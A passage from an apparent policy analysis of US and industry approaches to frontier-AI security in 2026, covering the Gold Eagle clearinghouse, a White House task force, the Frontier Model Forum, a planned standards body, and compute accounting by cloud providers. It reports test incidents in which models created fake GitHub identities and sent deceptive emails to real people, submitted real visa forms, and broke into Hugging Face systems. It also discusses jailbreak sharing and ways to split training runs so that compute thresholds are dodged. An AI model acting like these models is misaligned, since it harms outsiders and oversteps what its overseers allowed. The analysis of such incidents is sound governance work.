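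The administration can point to companies' cooperation as evidence for its approach. Forlini reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July, and Google said on 21 July that it had given officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. But both companies had just seen the government take Anthropic's models off the market, so their cooperation is weak evidence of what companies would do if the government had nothing to threaten them with.

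### Testing agreements in the United States and Britain

Older agreements are better evidence, because companies signed them before that happened. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to testing with the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, according to a news report reposted on longform.social. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies in collaboration with its British counterpart. On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

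Five leading developers had accepted government testing before Trump signed the order, and the practice had survived a change of president. Microsoft called such agreements essential to building trust in advanced AI. Companies may sign partly because a government test reassures customers, a commercial motive that doesn't depend on threats. The order gives a consulting role to the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, but does not mention CAISI itself. The classified benchmark belongs to the NSA and its partners, so a developer may deal with two sets of government testers.

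Most of the developers that Britain's AI Security Institute wants to examine are American, and the institute works with their agreement. In July 2026 it ran cybersecurity evaluations of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with important cyber safeguards switched off. Developers would probably not let an ordinary customer run such tests, and a demand backed by British law might not have secured as much access.

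Nolan reports that during those evaluations the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails to people who maintain real software. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access, and its researchers still don't fully understand why the models turned to real targets. It disclosed the episode and is building new network controls and monitoring. Government testers therefore need their own containment measures, and they may have to report incidents as well as receive reports of them.

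### Gold Eagle, from report to patch

The order set a deadline of 2 July 2026 for the clearinghouse, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The administration launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July. Gold Eagle is based in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA. The White House said reports of flaws were already arriving and staff had begun to rank the patches, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

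Gold Eagle's job is to handle the flood of flaws that AI models now find. The order lists its functions, and the law firm behind Paul Hastings' *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI-Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse* describes the plan as a single pipeline for findings, followed by guidance on repairs. A flaw in a free program that hospitals use to view medical scans might take this path (the flaw is invented):

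1. A developer's model finds the flaw, and the developer reports it through Gold Eagle's online platform.
2. Staff notice that two other companies have reported the same flaw and merge the three reports. They also try to stop different teams from scanning the same software.
3. Specialists confirm that the flaw is real and that an attacker could use it.
4. Staff rank it against other confirmed flaws. A flaw that could shut down hundreds of hospitals goes near the top.
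5. The volunteers who maintain the program write a patch.
6. Gold Eagle helps to distribute the patch, with instructions, and each hospital installs it.

Gold Eagle can do the early steps quickly, perhaps with AI. It can't do steps 5 and 6 alone, because other people control the software and the machines. Suppose maintainers receive 50 genuine flaws a month and can repair 20. The backlog grows by 30 a month, or 360 a year, however fast the clearinghouse works. But the clearinghouse can change which 20 they repair. If the ranking is good, attackers are left with the less useful flaws, which helps even if the number of repairs stays the same.

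The order gives cloud providers no role of their own, and the participating private companies weren't publicly known at launch. Providers could help most at step 6. A hospital that runs the program on its own machines must install the patch itself, while a provider that runs it as a service could fix it for thousands of customers at once. Google and Microsoft could also submit reports as developers. But Gold Eagle handles software flaws, and neither the order nor the descriptions of the pipeline include a way for cloud providers to report suspicious customers.

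No results, such as the number of reports received or patches installed, seem to be public. A month after the launch, Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was still unclear how much value the programme would create. The experts it interviewed doubted that a small, voluntary body could manage so many flaws, and questioned the Treasury's oversight, the funding for its central technology and its links with existing private hubs. One of them, the security executive Alex Stamos, saw no need for the government to intervene.

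His objection has some force, because industry and the states are building alternatives. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes them. With several hubs, though, a company has to choose where to report, and each hub may hold only part of the information needed to judge a flaw. A central body run by government could match the hubs' reports and compare them with intelligence about what attackers are looking for. But it would need the private hubs to share their reports, and so far nothing obliges them to.

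The lack of money for repairs is the more serious problem. The order tells budget officials to look for existing grants that could go to people developing AI tools to detect flaws, but it provides no dedicated funding for people who repair the flaws. In the example, that might raise the 50 and leave the 20 unchanged. Everything in the order depends on available appropriations. The order also tells agencies to help small operators get defensive tools and expands the hiring of security specialists, but neither measure pays the volunteers at step 5. ClearanceJobs' *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cyber Initiative to Counter Emerging Threats* (2026) quotes a commentator, Krell, who wants funded repair programmes and more support for the maintainers of open-source software.

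Krell reads the choice of the Treasury as a sign that the administration sees software flaws mainly as an economic and systemic risk. That makes some sense, because one flaw in widely used software can bring down many institutions at once, much as one failed bank can. The drawback is that banks may get attention first. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) notes an early emphasis on finance in the Treasury's statements. It also says it is unclear what obligations, if any, companies take on when they volunteer. A company's general counsel would want to know about any such obligations before the company sends anything.

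Another worry is that the government would be collecting software flaws in one place. heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* predicts that the NSA and other agencies will control the flaws they find and decide whether and when anyone fixes them. That goes beyond the order, which puts the Treasury in charge and makes the NSA one of several agencies the Treasury consults. But the order doesn't limit how long officials may keep a flaw secret, and the NSA could use unfixed flaws to spy on foreign networks. Attackers would also want the list, since it would show them which widely used programs had serious, confirmed flaws that nobody had fixed.

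Fast repairs are the best defence against both dangers, because a flaw loses most of its value once operators have installed the patch. With a backlog of 360, that defence looks weak. Without Gold Eagle, developers would still have records of the flaws in their own files, but a thief would have to break into several companies to collect them. Gold Eagle could hold less by deleting technical details once it has passed them to the maintainers, though this would make it somewhat harder to spot patterns.

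### Memorandum 11 and companies that decline

On 5 June 2026, three days after the order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, on AI in the military and intelligence agencies. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reports that it asks bodies including the FBI and Cairncross's office to maintain "deep, proactive" partnerships with the AI industry. GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that it also directs agencies to guard frontier models and the data centres that run them against foreign adversaries. Voluntary partnership looks strongest in this kind of security work. In the earlier scenario of stolen weights, a cloud provider whose security staff already worked with the FBI could begin a lockdown after a phone call, even if the caller couldn't explain how the FBI knew.

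The memorandum is also relevant to the objection that a company can refuse to join a voluntary scheme. One refusal weakens the whole arrangement because attackers can move to that company's model, as the criminals in the hospital emergency moved to a second developer's. Defenders can reply that companies want to keep the government as a customer. Eight leading AI companies agreed in May to put their products on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The memorandum allows agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy, as FEDagent's *President Trump Orders National Security Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption* explains. Small Wars Journal (2026) interprets it as requiring agencies to end those contracts, with waivers of no more than a year.

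That threat is poorly suited to improving safety, however. The contract rule protects the government's use of AI, and it was introduced during a dispute with Anthropic, which had resisted the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A company could lose its contracts over a safety policy and still not report its incidents. If developers see the government as a customer that punishes caution, they may tell it less. The threat also doesn't affect companies without government contracts.

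The administration is thus relying on both trust and pressure, which work against each other. Trust persuades companies to share what the government could never find by itself, and pressure brings in companies that would rather not take part. A little of both may work, just as people cooperate with a tax office that is usually reasonable and occasionally audits them. But the law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), already describes the order as "voluntary in form", and the argument from trust weakens as more companies come to agree with that description.

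### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Its charter calls for plans to respond to AI-enabled threats while "preventing overregulation and regulatory capture". The task force will consult critical infrastructure providers, AI companies, consumers and religious organisations, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

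Its first action was prompted by an incident at Anthropic, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the incident. During a test, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and disclosed it publicly in October.

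Supporters of voluntary reporting can fairly cite this case, because the company disclosed a problem that no official had found. But the public learned of it about five months after the first applications, and the harm was trivial, so the company had little to lose by disclosing it. The task force itself wasn't satisfied, and declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm.

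The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October. Michael's job is to build a system through which developers warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Clayton and Cairncross will run a working group on the safety accord that AI chief executives signed in September. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Yet the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, so it's unclear what would happen to a company that reported late.

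The charter that the task force adopted that day also gave the president's science advisers 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, on biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and on "model control and accountability" (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The last two topics partly address the criticism that the June order is too narrow. Under that order, a model that was mediocre at hacking would never become a covered frontier model, even if it could help someone make a pathogen or was skilled at deceiving its overseers. CAISI's separate tests cover some of the biological weapons risk. The new report is a start on loss of control, but it will only give advice and won't require any testing.

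Geller (2026) points out in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA is missing from the task force. That is odd, because CISA is the agency that hospitals and utilities would call in an attack. The administration can answer that CISA still does much of the work. It helps run Gold Eagle, and the day after the meeting it joined the NSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology in publishing voluntary practices for handling incidents during model training. Still, the task force decides how companies report incidents, so it could use someone with years of experience taking such reports.

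*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says that six weeks later, companies were still deciding for themselves how, when and what to report. Michael's system may change that if it gives companies one number to call and a clear list of what to report. But so far officials have described it as a channel for AI developers. The cloud provider that sees a dozen unusual accounts at hour 0 of the hospital emergency would still have to decide on its own whether to tell anyone.

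## The case for industry coordinating itself

Supporters of industry coordination want the companies to build that missing channel themselves. Before the hospital emergency, the cloud provider and the developer could agree on who would call whom, without waiting for the US government.

The companies also know the systems best. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) lists tasks for which only a developer can take primary responsibility, such as checking training data for security weaknesses and monitoring a model's use for illicit requests. Officials who write rules for such tasks have to keep up with changing technology. Ball notes that many thresholds meant to identify frontier models would have missed "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from an extra stage of training, even though they were plainly at the frontier. An industry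 body could change its threshold in a week, while a legislature might need to pass a new bill.

Companies can also act across borders more easily than governments can. When a developer blocks a way of misusing a model it hosts, the block can protect people in every country on the same day. Governments usually have to negotiate first. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI on 22 September 2026, but governments would still have to agree on who will do it.

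### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

The main industry body is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit launched in July 2023. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), given to a House subcommittee by the Forum's executive director, lists its six members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Three of the six rent out computing power at scale, so cloud providers and developers already belong to the same organisation. Oracle and CoreWeave, which also supply OpenAI, are not members.

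In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*:

- flaws in models, such as a new jailbreak
- threats to the models themselves, such as a group that is trying to gain unauthorised access to one
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as skill in cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, or the ability to act autonomously

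Suppose Anthropic discovers a phrase that makes its model stop refusing dangerous requests. It can tell the other five members of the Frontier Model Forum, whose models may have the same weakness, before criminals discover the phrase. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the others may use the information only for nine purposes, all related to safety or security. For example, they could use it to strengthen their safeguards or design a new test, but not to make a more attractive product. These limits make rivals more likely to talk, and the Forum also designed the arrangement to comply with competition law.

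The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, safety procedures and information about security flaws. They have also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, meaning questions that a scientist or an attacker might ask. The Forum says the exchange has led to concrete improvements, but its updates don't give the number of reports, how quickly they arrived or an example of a disaster averted.

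Developers also have little to lose by sharing jailbreaks, since every developer has them, and the sender can expect useful reports in return. A company whose agents had broken into someone else's systems would have far more to lose by telling its rivals. The Forum's first year is therefore good evidence that competitors can exchange technical information, but much weaker evidence that they would share a damaging secret.

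In the hospital emergency, the agreement might cover two of the seven messages: the cloud provider's tip to the developer, and the developer's warning to its rivals and other cloud providers. For that, the companies would have to be members, and they would have to read the agreement broadly because the criminals were using the model to attack a hospital rather than attacking the model itself. The other five messages go to or from CISA, which is outside the agreement. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier AI companies and is exploring how to share with governments.

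The Forum's history also qualifies the claim that companies move fast. A single company can close an account in minutes, but an agreement among six companies takes longer because all their legal departments have to accept it. The Forum's founding mandate was to set up secure channels among companies, governments and others. The companies took 20 months to sign an agreement among themselves, and almost three years after the launch the Forum was still only exploring channels with governments.

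The Forum wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from compulsory incident reporting. Companies will tell their peers about fewer near misses if doing so obliges them to report those near misses to a regulator. That worry is reasonable, and warnings about near misses are often the most useful. But with the two kept separate, a company under pressure could describe a serious incident as a near miss and tell only its peers, not the regulator.

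### Project Glasswing and early access for defenders

One company can sometimes help many others without a formal agreement among them. According to Meserole, Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, which tests whether an AI agent can find and exploit software flaws by itself. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to a model with strong cyber capabilities. OpenAI announced a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Meserole says such programmes aim to help trusted security specialists find and repair flaws faster, including in critical infrastructure.

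The value of early access comes from timing. Suppose a software maker with the new model needs 20 days to find and fix a flaw, while an attacker with the same model needs 5 days to find and exploit it. If both get the model on the same day, the software is exposed for 15 days. If the maker gets it 30 days earlier, the fix is ready before the attacker starts. (Customers still have to install the fix, which can take much longer.)

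Glasswing also supports the claim that companies can move before governments do. Anthropic published its first update on the project on 22 May 2026, eleven days before President Trump signed the order that provides for early access by trusted partners. But a company that runs its own programme chooses who gets in. It will tend to favour large organisations with the staff to run the model and handle the results, so small operators may miss out, as they may under the order.

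Such a programme is also hard to judge from the AI developer's account alone. The software's owners can give more reliable evidence, since they know which flaws were new and which they fixed. In March 2026, for instance, Mozilla published its own account of hardening the Firefox browser with Anthropic's red team (specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses). Meserole cites this account as evidence that AI agents can now find previously unknown flaws.

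Meserole also argues that Mythos should not have surprised anyone. In early 2025, researchers studying the trend in scores on a demanding software engineering test predicted that the best score would rise from about 60% at the start of that year to 87% in early 2026. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%, and Mythos later scored 93%. Meserole concludes that industry and government need stronger channels of communication, because policymakers knew little about the trend. He may be right, but the forecast was public, and officials who overlooked it might also overlook a private briefing unless it was somebody's job to act on it.

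### The planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want an organisation with more authority than the Forum. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful models before release. eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the idea with Google and Anthropic. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that talks had begun before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on companies to coordinate testing and auditing.

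Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to go ahead with an AI safety group without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The group, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), doesn't appear to have launched yet.

Self-regulation was a second choice for Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The White House had drafted an order for a regulator run jointly by government and industry, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting. The plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three developers to agree on standards within the industry before the government got further involved.

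SAFA's four main jobs would be to support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out how developers should carry out promises they have already made, and accredit auditors. The working group has not settled whether SAFA should also run tests itself. Some members think CAISI lacks the resources to do all the testing frontier models need, but nobody has decided how the two bodies would divide the work. Names under discussion for senior posts include Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, though the group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

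SAFA is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American brokers. But FINRA's authority comes largely from law. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, FINRA can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. SAFA's founders haven't said what enforcement powers it would have. Unless a law backed SAFA, a developer that disliked a ruling could presumably leave and keep selling its models.

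### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September 2026, five days after The Information's report on SAFA, Trump and executives of six companies signed a wider pledge at the White House. Its title is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four steps that a company training and deploying frontier models should take:

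1. Set up internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from getting into other systems in unintended ways.
2. Give an internal team the job of checking that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls.
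4. Set up an independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from the people in the first three steps and make sure that the company acts on them.

The OpenAI incident of 2026 shows what these steps could add. Controls of the first kind should have blocked the agents, or at least raised an alarm when the unauthorised traffic appeared in May. The internal team would have asked why engineers didn't understand the traffic until July. The auditor might have found the weakness beforehand, and the board committee would have had grounds to demand repairs. But all four steps improve supervision inside a company, and none requires it to warn outsiders, so none would have alerted Hugging Face, whose systems the agents entered.

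The companies did agree to meet regularly to develop standards, which might eventually cover warnings. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), the pledge has no penalties or timeline for now. A signatory that never hired an auditor would face no formal consequence. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other".

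Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the executives agreed the text. Of the three large cloud providers in the Forum, only Google signed. The missing signatures matter less because the four steps concern a company's own models, so signing would not have committed Amazon to reporting a suspicious cloud customer.

| Company | Frontier Model Forum | Planned standards body | Joint Commitment |
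|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Members | Planning it | Signed |
| Meta | Member | Not expected in the first round of evaluations | Signed |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Members | No reported role | Did not sign |
| Nvidia, xAI | Not members | No reported role | Signed |

Zuckerberg came up with the pledge and circulated a draft, and Huang helped win support for it. The pledge leaves room for stricter rules, even though both men had opposed the joint regulator and might be suspected of using the pledge to head off something stricter. Its text says that it may in time make sense to turn the steps into law. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the pledge in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI open.

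### Private certifiers with a public licence

Dean Ball's proposal would give private oversight some legal force. Under a new statute, the government would authorise and oversee private bodies that certify developers who meet a heightened standard of care. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from tort liability (lawsuits for compensation) when customers misuse their models.

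In the hospital emergency, patients might sue the developer whose model the criminals used. The law would protect a certified developer from that claim. It would not give the same protection if the developer's own agents broke into the hospital during a test, because no customer would have misused the model. Duball reports that OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident, which Ball's protection would probably not cover. Certified developers would therefore still have a financial reason to prevent loss of control.

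Whether developers would join depends on how much they expect lawsuits to cost them. If a developer expects misuse lawsuits to cost $10 million a year and certification costs $6 million, it saves $4 million by joining. If courts usually reject such claims and the expected cost is only $2 million, it stays out. The law on developers' liability is unsettled, so it is unclear which case is more realistic. Under the bargain, some victims would lose a claim against the company best able to pay.

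Ball wants several certifiers to compete so that different methods are tried. Developers might then pick whichever one was easiest to satisfy. He says the proposal includes safeguards against this race to the bottom, and a government that authorises certifiers could presumably stop authorising a lax one. But officials would need enough expertise to recognise laxness, and government's shortage of it is one of the main reasons for using private bodies.

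He would also have certifiers examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, because a review just before release misses internal use.

### Will companies keep promises that cost them money?

Critics' main objection is that the companies are assessing their own work. According to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the signatories had already taken or promised some of the steps in the Joint Commitment. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that leading developers already had guardrails like those the pledge describes, but these guardrails didn't stop the OpenAI agents.

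According to a New York Times report that Duball relays, OpenAI staff raised concerns about the security of the company's models months before the Hugging Face incident, and the company ignored them. Executives wanted faster testing, and the tests went ahead without proper security checks. If that account is right, managers had been warned and overruled the people with the expertise. An auditor and a board committee could help, but only if they can delay a test and worried employees can reach them directly.

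AI companies have kept some of their promises. The Forum's members set up the information-sharing scheme they had promised, though slowly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed cases in which their models got out of test environments or into other systems, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called for a culture of transparent reporting about accidents. But disclosure is the easiest kind of promise for outsiders to observe, and it's much harder to tell whether a company has kept a promise to slow down. In September, Amodei called for slower development. Altman supported him and then told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down. But the companies haven't agreed on how to measure "slower", so each could claim to have kept its promise.

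Competition gives developers a reason to break such promises. Suppose two developers each promise a month of outside testing before release. Skipping the testing would gain a developer 3 units of business from its rival and lose it only 1 through embarrassment, so it skips. Now suppose banks and hospitals, whose business is worth 4 units, refuse to buy models that aren't certified as tested. Skipping would then lose the developer 5 units and gain it 3, so it keeps its promise. A standards body could create that pressure without legal powers, provided that large customers cared about its certificates and it was willing to withhold one from a founding member.

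Supporters can also point to the companies' shared interest in avoiding a disaster, which also motivates self-policing in the nuclear industry. But this shared interest doesn't make the companies equally careful. A developer that has fallen behind may accept more risk than the leader would, since it has less to lose.

Smaller companies worry that safety standards will be used to keep them out. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Even a fair standard could hurt small firms, because much of the cost of an audit doesn't depend on the size of the company. A $5 million audit would take 0.05% of revenue at a company with $10 billion in sales, and 10% at one with $50 million. SAFA's planners intend to evaluate only models above a capability threshold, which would spare most small developers.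 But the large companies would still set the threshold, and a small developer would cross it if its model became good enough to threaten them.

No private body can bind a company that doesn't join. All six members of the Forum are American, so it has not yet shown that developers from rival countries can cooperate where their governments can't. Outsiders can also copy what members build. In adversarial distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one without permission. The copy gains much of the stronger model's ability but not its safeguards, and Meserole warns that criminals can use such a model freely once someone publishes its weights. Members could tell one another which accounts appear to be collecting outputs in bulk, and Meserole wants the government to clarify what they may legally share about this copying.

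Ball accepts that no system will control all AI development, and aims for "a modicum of order" at the frontier. Dangerous abilities tend to appear there first, and he expects each ability to become about ten times cheaper, and available to many more people, within roughly a year. If he is right, coordination among a few leading companies could give everyone else about a year to prepare. Much of the benefit would depend on the companies telling hospitals, utilities and governments what was coming, but so far their agreements mostly cover what they tell each other.

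## The case for overseeing AI through cloud providers

A developer can refuse to join an industry body, but it can't train a frontier model without tens of thousands of chips, and few companies own that many. Heim and colleagues want governments to use developers' dependence on cloud providers. Providers would check on their largest AI customers and report violations to the government, much as banks do to catch money launderers. Rules for developers would stay in place, and the provider's records would show what a developer did without relying on the developer's own account.

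### Why start with the computers

AI also needs data, algorithms and skilled people, but governments can't easily count those or take them away. A data centre with tens of thousands of chips is hard to hide, its owner can turn a customer away, and an inspector can count the machines. The AI supply chain is also unusually concentrated. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, writes that many steps in it have one to three manufacturers, while each of the sensitive nuclear goods that supplier countries control has 6 to 59. He thinks regulators could concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies.

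Regulators would rather measure a model's dangerous abilities than the computation used to train it. But as Belfield notes, people often discover those abilities only after training, when somebody could already have stolen the model. A cloud provider can estimate the computation during training, and the size of the order may reveal the customer's plans before training starts.

Cloud rental also allows finer control than a ban on chip exports. A ban blocks a country's hospitals along with its weapons laboratories, and it can't recover chips already sold. A cloud provider could serve the hospitals, refuse the laboratories, and change either decision later.

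### Four roles for a provider

Heim and colleagues propose four roles, and in 2024 they judged how feasible each one was with the tools that providers had.

| Role | What the provider would do | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securing | Protect the buildings, machines and networks that hold AI models | Adequate against opportunistic thieves, but not against state-backed hackers |
| Record keeping | Store data on who used which chips, and how much | High, because providers already do this for billing |
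| Verifying | Check who customers are and whether they are doing what they declared | Likely for identity, type of job and amount of computation; not possible for code or data |
| Enforcing | Limit or refuse service to customers that break the rules | High for a whole account; not possible for a single model |

Cloud providers and AI developers share responsibility for security. The provider guards the building and keeps customers' systems apart, while the developer must manage its own staff and decide who can open which files. A thief who bribes one of the developer's engineers may therefore be able to steal files from even a very secure data centre. Even so, a stricter security standard for the few sites that can train frontier models would protect every developer that rents there.

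Most records would stay with the provider, which would hand them over when a law or warrant required it. In defined cases, such as a very large training job, the provider would report without being asked. The records would be most useful after an incident, when investigators need to know which company rented the machines that an attacker or a runaway system used.

A provider could begin enforcement before training starts by withholding chips until the customer showed that it had notified the government or obtained any approval the law required. It could also slow a suspicious job during an investigation, and the same controls might stop a dangerous system in an emergency. Heim and colleagues found in 2024 that the US government had no explicit authority to make a provider halt a foreign customer's training because the model might be misused later. Its existing powers applied only to foreign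 customers with a record of malicious cyber activity.

### What a provider can check

Customers can fake many of the personal details that providers collect, and by 2024 websites were advertising AI-generated images of fake identity cards. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers use the checks that banks reserve for risky customers. These can include commissioning an intelligence report on the beneficial owner, the person or company that ultimately controls the customer. Such checks are expensive, but few customers rent enough chips to need them.

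Next, the provider would work out what kind of job the customer is running. A frontier training job in 2024 would probably have used tens of thousands of chips, kept them busy at a fairly constant rate, moved data among them in regular patterns and exchanged little data with the internet. Software can learn to recognise these features, but because frontier training is rare, even accurate software can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs, of which 10 are frontier training, and its software classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It would correctly flag 9 or 10 of the frontier training jobs and wrongly flag about 50 of the others.

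Heim and colleagues therefore don't rely on the software alone. The provider would first list the few hardware configurations it offers that are large enough for frontier training. Customers who wanted one would prove their identity and declare their plans. The software would then compare the job with the declaration, and staff would follow up on doubtful cases. In the example, phone calls might clear most of the 50 false alarms before any reached a regulator.

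A customer could disguise a training job by using unusual number formats, adding pointless network traffic or choosing a less efficient method. Each wastes computing time, which is expensive when a job costs tens of millions of dollars, though a government or a well-funded criminal group might still pay for it.

None of these checks can establish whether a model is safe. Customers might one day prove more about their jobs with a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip that hides its contents from the machine's owner. A developer could use one to show, without revealing its code, that it had run a particular safety test or left a certain dataset out of training. Chips already on sale contain the necessary parts, but Heim and colleagues noted that nobody had fully tested the method in commercial use.

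### Counting the operations in a training run

Compute accounting is an estimate of how many arithmetic operations a customer's jobs have used. The simplest version multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve, and the time. Suppose a developer rents 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and runs them at 40% of capacity for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

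20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 operations

That is about six times the 10^25 threshold above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. It is 62% of the 10^26 threshold in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump rescinded in January 2025. Running the same chips for 145 days instead of 90 would pass that threshold too.

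The provider can get the number of chips, their speed and the hours used from its bills, but it has to assume or measure the 40% utilization. A provider that assumed 70% would put this run at 1.1 × 10^26 and wrongly report it as over the American threshold. Counters inside the chips, the flow of data to and from their memory, or the electricity they draw can provide better evidence. But the total is only an upper limit for any one job, because a company would reach the same total if it spent the 90 days answering users' questions with an old model and did no training.

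Splitting the run among several providers is the obvious way to avoid the threshold. The table shows the same run with one provider, with ten at once, and with ten one after another.

| Arrangement | Chips at each provider | Time at each | Operations each one counts | Rate each one sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | 20,000 | 90 days | 6.2 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^18 a second |
| Ten at the same time | 2,000 | 90 days | 6.2 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^17 a second |
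| Ten in turn | 20,000 | 9 days | 6.2 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^18 a second |

If a customer splits a training run among ten providers, none of them counts enough operations to reach even the European threshold. Heim and colleagues want providers to track the rate of computation as well as the total. This would expose a customer who moved a partly trained model from one provider to the next, because each provider would see 20,000 chips working at full training speed, even though the job ran there for only nine days. Using all ten providers at once would hide the rate, but it is harder because the chips have to exchange data constantly during training, and in 2024 large jobs needed them to be in one place.

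Their other reply is that a threshold just above the largest existing models is hard to evade. The next generation usually needs about ten times as much computation, so a developer would have to find more than ten providers with enough capacity. But this reply doesn't apply to a threshold well below the frontier. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, according to Belfield, so it was already above the European threshold of 10^25. In the example, seven providers would be enough to keep each provider's total below that threshold.

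Thresholds therefore work reliably only if somebody adds up the providers' records and identity checks show which accounts belong to the same customer. If one owner used ten shell companies to rent 2,000 chips each, the pooled records would show ten modest customers unless the providers had traced the companies to their beneficial owner.

Cloud companies that pool information about their customers could break competition law or leak trade secrets. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities, so it probably doesn't cover ordinary records of chip use. It might be simpler for each provider to send its chip-use totals for large customers to a government office, which would add them up without telling the other providers anything.

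### Know-your-customer rules since 2021

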